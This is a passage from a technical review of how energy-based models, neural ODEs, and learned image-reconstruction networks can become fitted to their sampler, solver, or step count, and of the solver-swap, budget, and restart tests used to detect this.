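Decelle and colleagues traced all this to the mixing time, which grows during training. At first the distribution is nearly uniform and ten steps are enough. Later the chain takes longer to become independent of its starting point, and the fault appears once the mixing time exceeds k. This happened after about 1,000 updates for k = 10, about 10,000 for k = 500, and about 100,000 for k = 10,000. A chain length that passes a check early in training may therefore fail the same check at the end.

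They measured when a chain had converged by running one set of chains from random images and another from real digits until the two sets matched in quality. This restart test is better than using either start alone, as their results for contrastive divergence show. Machines trained from data starts with k = 10 had high log-likelihoods but could not generate a single digit from a random start. Data starts put the minimum in the right place in the bowl, which has only one valley. In a rugged landscape, short chains that begin at real digits never visit the areas far from those digits, so training never corrects them.

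The recommended training method depends on the purpose. For generating images, short chains from random starts train quickly and work well, provided the user stops at step k, the chain length used in training. On MNIST, persistent chains needed about 1,000 steps per update to match the image quality of ten-step chains from random starts. For scientific use, a Boltzmann machine has to be trained with chains longer than its mixing time. Biologists, for example, fit Boltzmann machines to protein sequences and infer structure from the learned connections, which makes sense only if the data are typical samples of the trained machine.

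### Why the fit is unavoidable with a short chain

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, proved that this behaviour follows from the training rule itself. They start from the fact that the distribution of drafts after k steps can be split in two:

(distribution after k steps) = p + (correction depending on k, the start and the energy)

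The correction fades as k grows past the mixing time. Training compares the data with drafts after k steps, so if it comes to rest, then

(average over the data) = (average under p) + (average effect of the correction)

The averages are again those of dE/dθ. The data fix the left side, so if the correction changes an average, the average under p must be wrong by exactly that amount. The trained model reproduces the statistics of the data only when it runs for k steps from the same kind of start, which is why quality peaks at k.

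The proof holds for any energy, provided that training converges and that the sampler can reach every state and satisfies a reversibility condition, as standard samplers do. The theorem concerns particular averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the images look realistic.

Agoritsas and colleagues also studied two models that they could solve analytically, a Gaussian model throughout training and a Boltzmann machine early in training. They described how short chains alter the learned parameters in these models, then checked the predictions numerically on a convolutional network and a Boltzmann machine. The noisy bowl is a Gaussian model with a single variable, and its misplaced minimum is the simplest example of the correction. The data mean is μ and the mean under p is 1.535μ, so the correction is −0.535μ.

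End-to-end training could produce a misfit, but maximum likelihood training with a chain that hasn't mixed normally produces one, even when the network is trained perfectly.

### Newer models on longer runs

*Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) still describes short, periodically restarted chains as the practical way to save computation, and notes that the resulting equilibrium distribution doesn't match the data.

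*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Its Transformer Energy-Based Model generates ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 pixels, working on a compressed version of each image. The model trains with 40 Langevin steps, and some chains restart from stored samples. Its images still contain some noise after 40 steps, and it reaches its best FID, 3.82, at 60 steps. That score is better than those of diffusion models of similar size run without guidance, a technique that sharpens their images.

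Between 60 and 120 steps, the pictures become sharper and easier to recognize, but FID gets worse because the samples concentrate on the most typical images of each class. Lee and colleagues present this as useful because it lets users trade variety for sharpness without retraining. The change is also a sign that the training chain hadn't converged, since a converged chain would give the same mix of images at steps 40, 60 and 120.

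The decline is much milder than in the 2020 flower images, which became garish, and this model tolerates 120 steps, three times its training budget. But 120 steps is short by the standards of the earlier work, and a landscape can seem sound at that length and still have a bad long-run distribution.

They also tried an optimizer swap, raising the step size from 500 to 1,500 while keeping 40 steps and the same noise, and saw a similar trade-off. This result is harder to interpret because a larger downhill step in Langevin sampling requires more noise. Tripling the step alone is like dividing the energy by a temperature of one third. That favours the most probable images even if the energy is perfect, so a swap tests the landscape only if the step and the noise change together.

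Other results suggest that the energy is informative even without its usual sampler. When the energy was used directly as a score for telling ImageNet pictures from other kinds of image, it averaged 0.717 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.549 to 0.598 for three diffusion models. In a separate experiment on simple scenes, Lee and colleagues summed energies to place several objects at chosen positions, and succeeded 96% of the time with one object, 77% with two and 27% with three. A diffusion method built for such combinations also fell to 26% with three objects, so a misfit to the sampler doesn't by itself explain the drop.

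The model's loss also includes a term that does pass a gradient through the sampler, but only through its last step. This term holds the energy function fixed and adjusts that step toward low-energy images, while a second term keeps the samples varied. Lee and colleagues say the first term counteracts a failure in which the network learns an energy function that its own sampler can't descend. The idea comes from *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020), where training without these terms always ended with the sampler producing nearly identical images.

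A gradient through the sampler kept the landscape usable, as in Amos and Yarats's cart-and-pole experiment. Running versions of the image model with and without the extra terms for thousands of steps would show whether those terms also bring p closer to the data.

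## Neural differential equations under a change of solver

Testing whether an image generator has become fitted to its sampler can take thousands of extra steps. Testing a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, takes less computation because the equation has exactly one solution for each input, and any sufficiently accurate solver should find it.

A neural ODE is a refinement network without an energy. It takes the current draft z and outputs a velocity f(z), the direction and speed at which the draft should move. The stated rule is that the draft starts at the input and follows this velocity continuously for a fixed time, here one unit:

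dz/dt = f(z)

A computer can only take steps, so a numerical solver approximates the path. The solver plays the part of the fixed optimizer. Euler's method, the simplest one, evaluates the velocity at the current draft and moves in a straight line for a time h:

z(t+h) = z(t) + h·f(z(t))

The solver's error is the distance between its endpoint and the endpoint of the exact path. Halving the step size h roughly halves the error of Euler's method. It cuts the error to about a quarter for the midpoint method, which evaluates the velocity again halfway through each step, and to about a sixteenth for the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which combines four evaluations per step.

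Gradient descent is Euler's method with f(z) = −dE/dz and step size h = γ. Training is usually end-to-end, so a neural ODE can adapt to its solver much as an energy function can adapt to gradient descent.

### One step that multiplies by e

Suppose the task is to multiply any number x by e, about 2.718. The flow dx/dt = x does this exactly in one unit of time. If a network has a single adjustable rate w, so that dx/dt = wx, and is trained through one Euler step of size 1, its output is (1 + w)x. The error is then zero only if w = e − 1 ≈ 1.718. This learned rate is 72% higher than the correct rate of 1 because the Euler step uses only the starting slope, while the true curve gets steeper as x grows.

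The table shows how a starting value of 1 changes under other solvers. The last column is for a network that is instead trained through one RK4 step and learns a rate of 1.004.

| Solver at test time | True flow (rate 1) | Trained with one Euler step (rate 1.718) | Trained with one RK4 step (rate 1.004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Euler step | 2.00 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| Two Euler half-steps | 2.25 | 3.46 | 2.26 |
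| One midpoint step | 2.50 | 4.19 | 2.51 |
| One RK4 step | 2.71 | 5.40 | 2.72 |
| Exact solution | 2.72 | 5.57 | 2.73 |

As the solver improves, the true flow approaches the right answer, while the Euler-trained network starts at the right answer and moves away from it. The RK4-trained network also gives a bad answer, 2.00, when a single Euler step replaces its own solver, but this isn't evidence against the network, because the true flow does just as badly with the same step. The test is therefore fair only if the new solver's error is no larger than the original's.

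The Euler-trained network went wrong with just one step. There is then no later step to account for, so end-to-end and local training are the same, and a stop-gradient between steps would have nothing to block. The fault comes from comparing the data with the output of an inaccurate solver.

### Accurate with one solver only

Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this reasoning in *ResNet After All?*. They argued that if a trained network represents a true flow, every solver with similar or smaller error should give the same predictions. The first version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020), reports results on two synthetic datasets and on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

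In one synthetic task, the points lie on three concentric spheres, and the inner and outer spheres share a label. In the other, a particle rolls with friction through a landscape with three valleys, and the network has to predict which valley it stops in, given its starting position and velocity. A real differential equation generates the labels in this second task, so a neural ODE should suit it well.

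Each network passed its final draft to a simple linear classifier. Ott and colleagues trained the networks with Euler's method or RK4, using step sizes from a single step down to 1/256, then tested each network at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its training step size. They also tested the Euler-trained networks with the midpoint method and RK4. They averaged the results over five runs in which training succeeded.

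When networks were tested with the solver used in training, their accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. Networks trained with large steps lost accuracy when a more accurate solver replaced their own. Ott and colleagues call this drop sharp but show it only in plots. For networks trained with steps below a critical size, the choice of test solver made no clear difference, provided its error was no larger than the training solver's. The critical step size was larger for RK4 than for Euler's method, as expected from the difference in their errors.

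Ordinary accuracy figures therefore can't answer the question. *INDEQS* (2026), a study of neural differential equations, reports that Euler's method and RK4 reach similar validation error at the smallest step sizes. The comparison also includes training time, so each setting apparently had its own training run. Testing a change of solver would have required running one trained network with both solvers.

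A network that passes the test has learned a flow, but not necessarily the one that generated the data. In the particle task, the true motion converges on the bottom of a valley. The trained networks had no such resting points, even with 256 steps. They only pushed the classes toward different regions, which was enough for classification.

### Paths that cross

The intermediate drafts can also reveal the fault. Under mild smoothness conditions, two exact solutions of an equation like dz/dt = f(z) can't cross, because the velocity at the shared point would determine a single path from there on. Paths computed with large solver steps can cross. In the particle task, the paths crossed with a training step of 1/8 but not with 1/256. On the concentric spheres, a network trained with a step of 1/2 relied on crossings to separate the classes, and a finer solver removed those crossings.

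*On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) has an example in which this happens even with one number. When the multiply-by-e network is trained through two Euler half-steps, its output is (1 + w/2)²x, and the error is zero at two rates, w = 1.297 and w = −5.297. At the negative rate, a draft that starts at 1 moves to −1.649 and then to 2.718, while one that starts at −1 moves to 1.649 and then to −2.718, so their paths cross. An exact solver would shrink the draft from 1 to 0.005, because the equation learned at that rate describes rapid decay.

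Inspecting the drafts would not reveal that the other rate is wrong. Starting from 1, the draft moves to 1.649 and then to 2.718, which match the true flow after half a unit of time and one full unit. They match only because the error in the rate cancels the solver's error at each step. An exact solver using the same rate would give 3.66 after one unit.

Ott and colleagues found similar limits to the crossing check. They constructed a smooth flow whose Euler paths, from one set of starting points, don't cross at a step of 1, cross at 1/2 and separate again at 1/32. Adding a second set of starting points produced crossings at the largest step too. The absence of crossings at one step size is therefore weak evidence that paths won't cross at a smaller one.

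They also showed that a classifier can exploit solver error even when no trajectories cross. In a hand-built example, four points circle outward at increasing speed, and Euler's method slightly misjudges the rotation at every step. A step of about 0.003 looks small but is too large for a flow this fast, and the accumulated error happens to leave the two classes on opposite sides of a straight line. With a step ten times smaller, no straight line separates them.

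The effect doesn't depend on fixed steps or on the usual way of computing gradients. Adaptive solvers, which adjust their step size to meet an error tolerance, showed a similar critical tolerance in most of the experiments. So did networks trained by the adjoint method, which computes gradients by solving a second differential equation backward in time instead of storing the solver's steps and working back through them.

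### Swapping solvers during training

A network can pass the test early in training and fail it later, because its velocities keep changing. Ott and colleagues therefore built the swap into the training loop. The run starts from a step size given by a standard rule, and every 50 training iterations the procedure does the following:

1. Measure accuracy on one batch with the training solver and with a test solver whose error is roughly 50 times smaller.
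2. If the two accuracies differ by more than 0.1, halve the training step.
3. Otherwise, try a step 10% larger, and keep it if accuracy still agrees with the test solver's.

With Euler's method for training and the midpoint method for testing, this approach did about as well as a grid search, which trains a separate network at each step size. The table shows how many times the solver evaluates the network, averaged over training iterations. For the grid search, it shows a range whose ends are the averages on either side of the critical step.

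| Dataset | Cost, grid search | Accuracy | Cost, automatic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres (2D) | 65–129 | 99.2% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| Particle, three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |

The two synthetic problems needed finer steps than the images did, so input size is a poor guide to the critical step.

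The step size never stabilized: it grew until the network began to fit to the solver and the accuracies diverged, and then the procedure halved it. Further training at the smaller step corrected this, which suggests that this kind of fitting is reversible if it is detected.

The threshold is loose, though, because a gap of up to ten percentage points on one batch counts as agreement. Accuracy is also unaffected by any shift that leaves a draft on the same side of the classifier's boundary. For example, the multiply-by-e network would have perfect accuracy if the classifier only tested whether the answer was above 2.

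In *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Gusak, Daulbaev and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent the problem by randomly choosing a slightly different Runge–Kutta method for each pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against one kind of deliberately misleading image rose from 31.8% to 32.8%, with a standard error of about one point on the first figure. This is weak evidence of a benefit, and it concerns resistance to attack, not agreement between solvers.

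### The equation the network learns instead

Numerical analysts have long studied a solver's error by finding the slightly different equation that its output solves exactly, a method called backward error analysis. Zhu and colleagues reversed this for neural ODEs by looking for the equation that an inaccurate solver would turn into the true equation's exact solution. Training should find this equation because it gives zero error. *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) had set out the same idea earlier.

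For Euler's method and a one-dimensional velocity f, with primes for derivatives, the learned velocity is a series in the step size:

f + (h/2)·f′f + (h²/6)·(f″f² + f′f′f) + …

In the multiply-by-e problem, f(x) = x, so f′ = 1 and f″ = 0. With h = 1, the terms of the series are x, x/2, x/6, x/24 and so on. They add up to (e − 1)x, which gives the rate of 1.718 without any training.

Zhu and colleagues proved that, for small enough steps, the gap between the learned velocity and the true one is at most

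C·hᵖ + 1.58·L

Here p is the order of the solver (1 for Euler's method, 2 for midpoint, 4 for RK4), C is a constant, and L is the remaining prediction error per unit of time. More data and longer training can reduce L, but only a smaller step or a better solver reduces the first term. For networks trained on a swinging pendulum, the error grew as h to the power 1.01 with Euler's method and 1.97 with midpoint, close to the predicted 1 and 2.

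A frictionless pendulum conserves energy, but a network trained through a standard explicit solver such as RK4 learns an equation that generally does not, however well it fits the data. In the pendulum experiment, the predicted motion slowly drifted from the real motion and followed the modified equation.

The theorem assumes that a true differential equation produced the data and that the learned velocity stays smooth and bounded, which excludes solutions like the rate of −5.297. It doesn't cover adaptive steps. It also doesn't establish what an image classifier learns, because no true flow leads from a photograph to its label, so the solver swap remains an empirical test for classifiers.

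### Convergence tests for learned physics

In physical modelling the network predicts a whole trajectory, so the test can measure distances instead of counting correct labels. In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) borrow the convergence test that engineers use to check simulation software. They train a network on measurements spaced Δt apart, with one solver step per interval, and then run it with many step sizes above and below Δt. The network passes if its error at every smaller step size exceeds its error at Δt by no more than a chosen margin.

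The first test system was a harmonic oscillator, an idealized spring, with Δt = 0.1. The network was linear, so it could have represented the true equation exactly. The Euler-trained network's error was very low at a step of 0.1 but much higher at even slightly larger or smaller steps. The RK4-trained network's error fell as the step shrank and then levelled off. The same contrast appeared on two versions of a pendulum, a predator–prey model and a swirling fluid. Failing networks typically had errors orders of magnitude larger at small steps, so the exact margin hardly mattered.

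Training with a better solver only raises the step size at which the network fails. On the oscillator, the midpoint-trained network passed at Δt = 0.01 but failed at 0.2, and even the RK4-trained network failed at 0.5.

The test also measures the size of the fault. For a simple linear equation, Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the error at the training step reflects only imperfect training, because the wrong rate and the solver's error cancel. As the step shrinks, they no longer cancel, and the error approaches a level that includes both sources of error. The difference between this level and the error at the training step estimates how much of the fit depends on the solver. In the multiply-by-e example, the error is 0 at the training step and approaches 2.86 as the step shrinks.

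The Euler-trained network still failed when the intervals between pendulum measurements varied around 0.05, and its error was lowest near the average interval. In the two-parameter bowl, varying the number of steps pushes training toward a sound solution because that solution has zero error at every step count. But the true pendulum equation has a positive training error at every interval, since Euler's method can't follow it exactly, so training settles on a compromise between the intervals.

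Krishnapriyan and colleagues then found the same failure in SINDy, which runs no solver during training. SINDy estimates velocities from the data and fits a short formula to them. Its crudest estimate divides the change between two neighbouring measurements by Δt, which is Euler's method rearranged. Formulas fitted to those estimates failed the convergence test, but formulas fitted to more accurate estimates from four measurements passed, so local training also depends on the accuracy of its targets.

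A network trained on true velocities has no solver error to compensate for. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) describes this as the direct way to learn the dynamics. But *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) points out that scientists usually observe positions over time, not velocities. It trains through the solver with eight RK4 steps between observations, which are small enough to keep the solver's error within the accuracy it needs.

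Solver independence has practical value. In *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks*, Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers using higher-order solvers and could then run them with fewer steps, or another solver, with little or no loss of accuracy. They argue that a network whose formula resembles Euler's method isn't necessarily a solver for a continuous equation, and that whether it is one depends on its behaviour after training.

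### When a failed swap is a fair failure

Changing the solver can make a sound network fail, as doubling the step size did in the steep bowl. Westny, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-Informed Initialization of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, point to stability as a cause. If a quantity decays at a rate of 2.5 and the solver takes steps of size 1, each RK4 step multiplies it by 0.65, so it shrinks, but each Euler step multiplies it by −1.5, so its sign alternates and its magnitude grows without limit. A sound network trained with RK4 could therefore fail badly after a switch to Euler's method.

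The same caution applies to *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025), which describes a plain neural ODE trained on one electrical spike from a nerve cell and run for about seven. The spikes faded with all three test solvers, but faded most with a simple explicit one. Simple explicit solvers handle nerve equations poorly because these equations mix very fast and very slow changes, so the gap between solvers may reflect the test solver's own error.

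Requiring the new solver to have a smaller error removes most of these false alarms. A higher-order solver doesn't guarantee a smaller error at large steps, so the safest procedure is to keep shrinking the step until the output stops changing. For a smooth velocity, the starting point and running time determine a single endpoint, and all accurate solvers converge on it. If a network's answers change as the step shrinks, the network fails the test because its original answers did not follow from its own differential equation. The test doesn't require knowing the true equation.

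Swaps between energy minimizers often have no such reference point. If the energy has several minima, gradient descent and Newton's method can reach different ones, and this disagreement doesn't show that the network is at fault. The pass mark is equally clear only when there is a single minimum, as in the bowl. Solver swaps in equilibrium models and sampler changes in diffusion models need their own pass marks.

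Treating gradient descent as a solver would restore a clear pass mark, but it would test a different rule. In the shaped bowl, ten steps of 0.1 reach y\*, and following the slope exactly for the same total time reaches 0.97y\*, so the network nearly passes as a flow even though its minimum is at 1.535y\*. Detecting the misplaced minimum would still require a longer run or a check of the slope.

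## Image reconstruction with separately trained and jointly trained parts

Image reconstruction allows a more direct comparison of local and end-to-end training, because researchers run much the same optimizers with learned parts trained in either way. The task is to recover an image from blurred or incomplete measurements. An MRI scanner, for example, records an image's spatial frequencies line by line, and skipping three lines out of four makes the scan about four times as fast. Many different images then fit the measurements, and a common way to choose among them is to minimize a sum of two terms:

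½‖Hx − y‖² + λR(x)

Here x is the draft image, y is the measurements, and H is the known physics that turns an image into measurements. The first term, the data fit, is zero when applying H to the draft gives exactly the measurements. The second term, the regularizer, should be low for natural-looking images and high for noise and artefacts, and λ sets its weight. The sum is an energy, but training can change only the regularizer.

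The usual score is again peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). A 1 dB drop means about 26% more squared error, and a 3 dB drop means about double the squared error.

### Three ways to train the learned part

A plug-and-play method starts with a network trained only to remove noise from images. The optimizer then alternates between improving the data fit and denoising:

x ← D(x − η·Hᵀ(Hx − y))

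D is the denoiser, η is the step size, and Hᵀ(Hx − y) is the gradient of the data-fit term. In the classical algorithm, D is a proximal step, which finds the best compromise between staying close to its input and lowering R. Finding that compromise is a denoising problem, so a trained denoiser can replace the proximal step. This is an extreme form of local training, because the denoiser learns without the optimizer, the measurements or any later step.

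An unrolled reconstruction network runs a similar alternation for a fixed number of steps and trains D on the error of the final draft. Memory use grows with the number of steps, so these networks often have ten or fewer.

An equilibrium network repeats one step until the draft stops changing, and is trained end-to-end on the error at that resting point. Its gradient can be computed from the resting point alone, without storing the earlier drafts. In the two-parameter bowl, the draft comes to rest at m whatever the steepness, so zero error requires m = y\*. Equilibrium training therefore cannot fit the landscape to a step count, provided the draft has stopped changing.

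### Running past the training depth

Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, compared the three approaches on deblurring, MRI and compressed sensing, which recovers an image from far fewer measurements than it has pixels. They trained the unrolled networks to run for ten steps, then plotted reconstruction quality in decibels against the number of steps at test time. The unrolled networks' quality rises as the number of steps approaches ten and drops beyond it. The equilibrium networks keep their accuracy on longer runs, so a user can choose the number of steps at test time.

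The drop resembles the overshoot in the shaped bowl, but it could also come from instability. Training never included an eleventh draft, so the network's step may be unstable there and magnify small errors. A much longer run would help to separate the two explanations, because the draft will eventually settle only if it is heading for a misplaced resting point. Either way, the procedure would not stop by itself at the ten-step output.

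End-to-end training through a fixed number of steps does not always have this effect. *Solving Phase Retrieval with a Learned Reference* (2020) concerns measurements that record the strength of each frequency but not its phase. Adding a known reference image to the unknown image before measuring makes recovery easier, and the reference is learned by training through unrolled steps. With references trained for one step or for 50, running more steps at test time improved the reconstruction until its quality levelled off.

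The difference probably arises because training an unrolled denoiser can change the point where the optimizer settles. Training the reference changes the optimizer's path, but the true image still fits noiseless measurements perfectly, whatever the reference.

### One denoiser under several optimizers

A plug-and-play denoiser is trained separately from the reconstruction optimizer, so it can't have learned to steer it. Swapping the optimizer therefore shows how much the result changes when the denoiser has not learned to steer.

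*On Maximum-a-Posteriori estimation with Plug & Play priors and stochastic gradient descent* (2022) reports such a swap among four optimizers on a denoising task, using six images with ten noise samples each. The plugged-in denoiser had been trained to remove noise one-sixth as strong as that in the test images. The optimizers were stochastic gradient descent, two splitting methods that alternate between fitting the data and applying the denoiser, and the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which also alternates but keeps a running correction between the two steps.

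| Optimizer | Overall quality (dB) |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 27.65 |
| Backward–backward splitting | 27.65 |
| Forward–backward splitting | 27.56 |
| ADMM | 27.37 |

The scores differ by at most 0.28 dB, although the optimizers made visibly different compromises in the images.

Some of this variation comes from the method itself. *Instabilities in Plug-and-Play (PnP) algorithms from a learned denoiser* (2021) explains that with a true convex regularizer, forward–backward splitting and ADMM reach the same minimizer, and their settings affect only how they reach it. With a general denoiser, the settings can also change the result.

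A single pixel is enough to show why. Suppose the measurement is y = 1, H does nothing, and the denoiser multiplies its input by 0.9. The alternating step is then

x ← 0.9·(x − η(x − 1))

The draft converges to 0.90 with η = 1, 0.82 with η = 0.5, and 0.47 with η = 0.1. A smaller step applies less of the data fit per round but the same amount of denoising, so the denoiser has more influence. A true proximal step would denoise less as η decreased, so the draft would still converge to 0.90. A fair swap therefore requires adjusting the denoiser's strength whenever the step size changes.

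ADMM uses a penalty weight instead of a step size. In this example, it rests at the same value as the alternating step if that weight is 1/η. Unlike ADMM, the alternating step has a limit on its step size η. *Plug and play methods for magnetic resonance imaging (long version)* (2019) points out that this limit restricts which resting points an accelerated version can reach. In the one-pixel example, the usual limit is η = 1, so the draft can't rest above 0.90, while ADMM with a penalty weight of 0.1 rests at 0.99. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) says that the step-size limit often hurts the performance of forward–backward splitting, which makes ADMM preferable in practice. An optimizer can therefore score better because its settings cover a wider range, regardless of how the network was trained.

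### When a plugged-in denoiser settles

The budget test also needs care, because a plug-and-play method may have no fixed point. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* notes that without a convergence guarantee, it is unclear how many steps to run. If the reconstruction gets worse over a long run, the cause could be instability in a denoiser that was trained separately from the optimizer.

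*Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers* (2019) gives a condition that rules this out for forward–backward splitting and ADMM. The correction that the denoiser makes, D(x) − x, must not change too quickly from one image to another. If two images are a distance d apart, their corrections may differ by at most εd. For forward–backward splitting, *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers* (2025) gives the limit as

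ε < 2μ/(L − μ)

where μ and L are the smallest and largest curvatures of the data fit. When measurements are missing, some changes to the image leave the data fit unchanged, so μ is zero and no denoiser can meet the condition. Fast MRI is such a case.

The 2025 paper proves convergence without requiring μ to be positive, as long as L is below 1 and the denoiser is exactly the one that minimizes mean squared error. A trained network only approximates that denoiser. Convergence also guarantees only that longer runs stop changing the image, which may still be poor.

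Another remedy is to build the denoiser from an explicit regularizer. In *i-DEQ* (Clerc, Renaud and colleagues, 2026), the denoiser subtracts the gradient of a learned function g(x) = ½‖x − N(x)‖², where N is a neural network. The reconstruction then has a well-defined energy function, and in the plain gradient version the step size no longer affects where the gradient of that energy is zero.

Clerc and colleagues tested four plug-and-play optimizers with this architecture on MRI scans taken at eight times the normal speed. Plain gradient steps reached 27.31 dB and a proximal variant reached 27.62 dB. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, raised these to 27.75 and 27.95 dB. The energy is not convex, so different optimizers can converge to different local minima, and tuning adds further variation in the results.

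That 0.64 dB spread affects the comparison between training methods. Two unrolled networks in the same test scored 26.85 and 27.52 dB. Both scored below the best plug-and-play optimizer, but the 27.52 dB network scored above the worst one. The unrolled networks also showed signs of overfitting, since they had only 100 training images.

### The price of training the parts separately

When more data are available, unrolled networks usually outperform plug-and-play methods. *Training Adaptive Reconstruction Networks for Blind Inverse Problems* (2022) reports that plug-and-play scored 1 to 2 dB lower than unrolled networks on MRI, about 1 dB lower on deblurring and less than 1 dB lower on computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-rays taken at many angles.

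Mehta, Kitichotkul and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Deep Equilibrium Models for Imaging Inverse Problems*, compared all three approaches and found larger gaps:

| Method | MRI (dB) | CT (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-play or a close relative | 25.07 | 31.90 |
| Unrolled, seven steps | 29.57 | 35.80 |
| Equilibrium | 32.61 | 36.77 |
| One-pass network | 30.59 | 36.33 |

These gaps overstate the disadvantage of local training. The plug-and-play method used a different network because the other methods' network had performed poorly as a plain denoiser. The unrolled networks also performed worse than a one-pass network that cleaned up a rough reconstruction, so they make a weak benchmark for end-to-end training.

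Clerc and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because their equilibrium networks use the same architecture and the same kind of momentum steps as two of the plug-and-play methods. On MRI, equilibrium training raised the score from 27.75 to 28.21 dB with gradient steps and from 27.95 to 28.28 dB with proximal steps. The gain was 1.24 dB on motion blur and 4.13 dB on one kind of non-Gaussian noise. Part of each gain may come from fitting the network and the weight λ to the task, which plug-and-play training doesn't do. Each test set had only 20 images.

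These equilibrium networks pass the training gradient through one step at the approximate fixed point, so they can benefit from a loss on the final output without backpropagating through every iteration. But Mehta and colleagues found that this shortcut lowered reconstruction quality by 0.10 dB on MRI and 3.97 dB on CT, compared with the full equilibrium gradient.

Equilibrium training also depends on the network's iterations getting close enough to equilibrium. In Clerc and colleagues' MRI experiment, a standard equilibrium network soon became unstable with 100 steps per training example. It did better with 200 steps, but its quality still dropped sharply. The version with momentum stayed stable with 100 steps.

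Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, compared two ways of training a regularizer while keeping its architecture fixed. One trained it to denoise. The other, an end-to-end method called bilevel learning, minimized the full energy for each example and trained the regularizer on the error of the result. The two methods gave nearly the same results for convex regularizers, but the best nonconvex ones performed much worse without end-to-end training.

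A denoising loss trains the regularizer on images with a chosen amount of added noise. With strong noise, the regularizer learns a blurred version of what natural images look like, while with weak noise it is unreliable far from natural images, where the solver's early estimates may be. A flexible nonconvex regularizer can probably make larger errors there. The gain from bilevel learning didn't depend on stopping at a particular step, because the solver ran until its steps became small.

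Plug-and-play methods train the denoiser locally and without the reconstruction task. Greedy Learning for Accelerated MRI (GLEAM) also trains locally, but keeps the reconstruction task. Ozturkler, Sahiner and colleagues (2022) split an unrolled network into modules and trained each one to reproduce the fully sampled image from the previous module's output, with no gradient passing between modules. They found that this generalized as well as end-to-end training. With the same amount of memory, it did better by 1.1 dB on two-dimensional scans and 1.8 dB on three-dimensional ones, because local training left room for a larger network.

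In *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction*, Mëhillaj and Konukoglu (2026) trained the parts of one architecture both separately and jointly, and found a clear drawback. Each network had 15 steps, with separate weights for every step, and about 116 million parameters. They grouped the knee scans by a measure of noise in the original data.

| Scans and speed-up | End-to-end (dB) | GLEAM (dB) | Cost (dB) |
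|---|---|---|---|
| Knee, cleaner scans, 4× | 32.41 | 31.94 | 0.47 |
| Knee, cleaner scans, 8× | 29.90 | 29.33 | 0.57 |
| Knee, noisier scans, 4× | 26.83 | 26.64 | 0.19 |
| Knee, noisier scans, 8× | 25.79 | 25.51 | 0.28 |
| Brain, 4× | 37.42 | 35.76 | 1.66 |
| Brain, 8× | 34.38 | 32.11 | 2.27 |

On the brain scans at 8×, local training raised the normalized squared error by 70%, from 0.0106 to 0.0180. This is the best estimate here of how much accuracy local training loses, because the architecture, the data and the final goal all stayed the same. The 2022 experiments used other architectures and much less brain data (858 training slices), which may have reduced the advantage of end-to-end training. The table can't show whether local training prevents steering on longer runs, because a network with separate weights for each step has no weights for a sixteenth step.

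The choice of local target matters too. Mëhillaj and Konukoglu also trained each step to move the draft along a prescribed path from the undersampled image to the fully sampled one. On the cleaner knee scans at 8×, this scored 25.50 dB, 4.4 dB below end-to-end training. They suggest that intermediate targets can conflict with producing the best final image. The two needn't conflict if every step is also trained on the final error. *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) reports that improving an unrolled network's intermediate estimates also improves its final output.

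Mëhillaj and Konukoglu's own method updates one randomly chosen step at a time, but still uses the error of the final image, passed back through the later steps. It scored only 0.11 dB lower than updating every step together in an eight-step network that shared its weights across steps. Updating steps separately therefore need not reduce image quality much if each step is still trained on the final error. Sharing the weights was important, however. With 15 separately weighted steps, the method scored 29.10 dB on the cleaner knee scans at 8×, below GLEAM's 29.33, because each step received only one update in fifteen.

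## Recurrent networks given more steps and new starting points

Some refinement networks have no hand-written optimizer to replace. The network itself computes the next draft from the current draft z and the input x:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), x)

The draft is usually a hidden state, a list of numbers that a final layer decodes into an answer such as a completed Sudoku grid. Because the network learns the whole update and has no energy function, the only tests that apply are a budget test, a restart test and a change of fixed-point solver. A fixed-point solver looks for a state z that the learned update f leaves unchanged, and the simplest solver applies f repeatedly. The closest substitute for a stationarity check is the residual, the size of f(z, x) − z, which is zero if another step would not change the state.

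A recurrent network has no separate optimizer, so steering may instead mean that the network reaches the right answer only after a particular number of steps, or only from its usual starting state.

### Path independence

An equilibrium model is meant to reach a fixed point, a state z\* with z\* = f(z\*, x), as are the equilibrium networks for image reconstruction. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) uses the term broadly, to include networks that repeat f or use a root-finding algorithm, whether training passes gradients through every step or uses only the end state.

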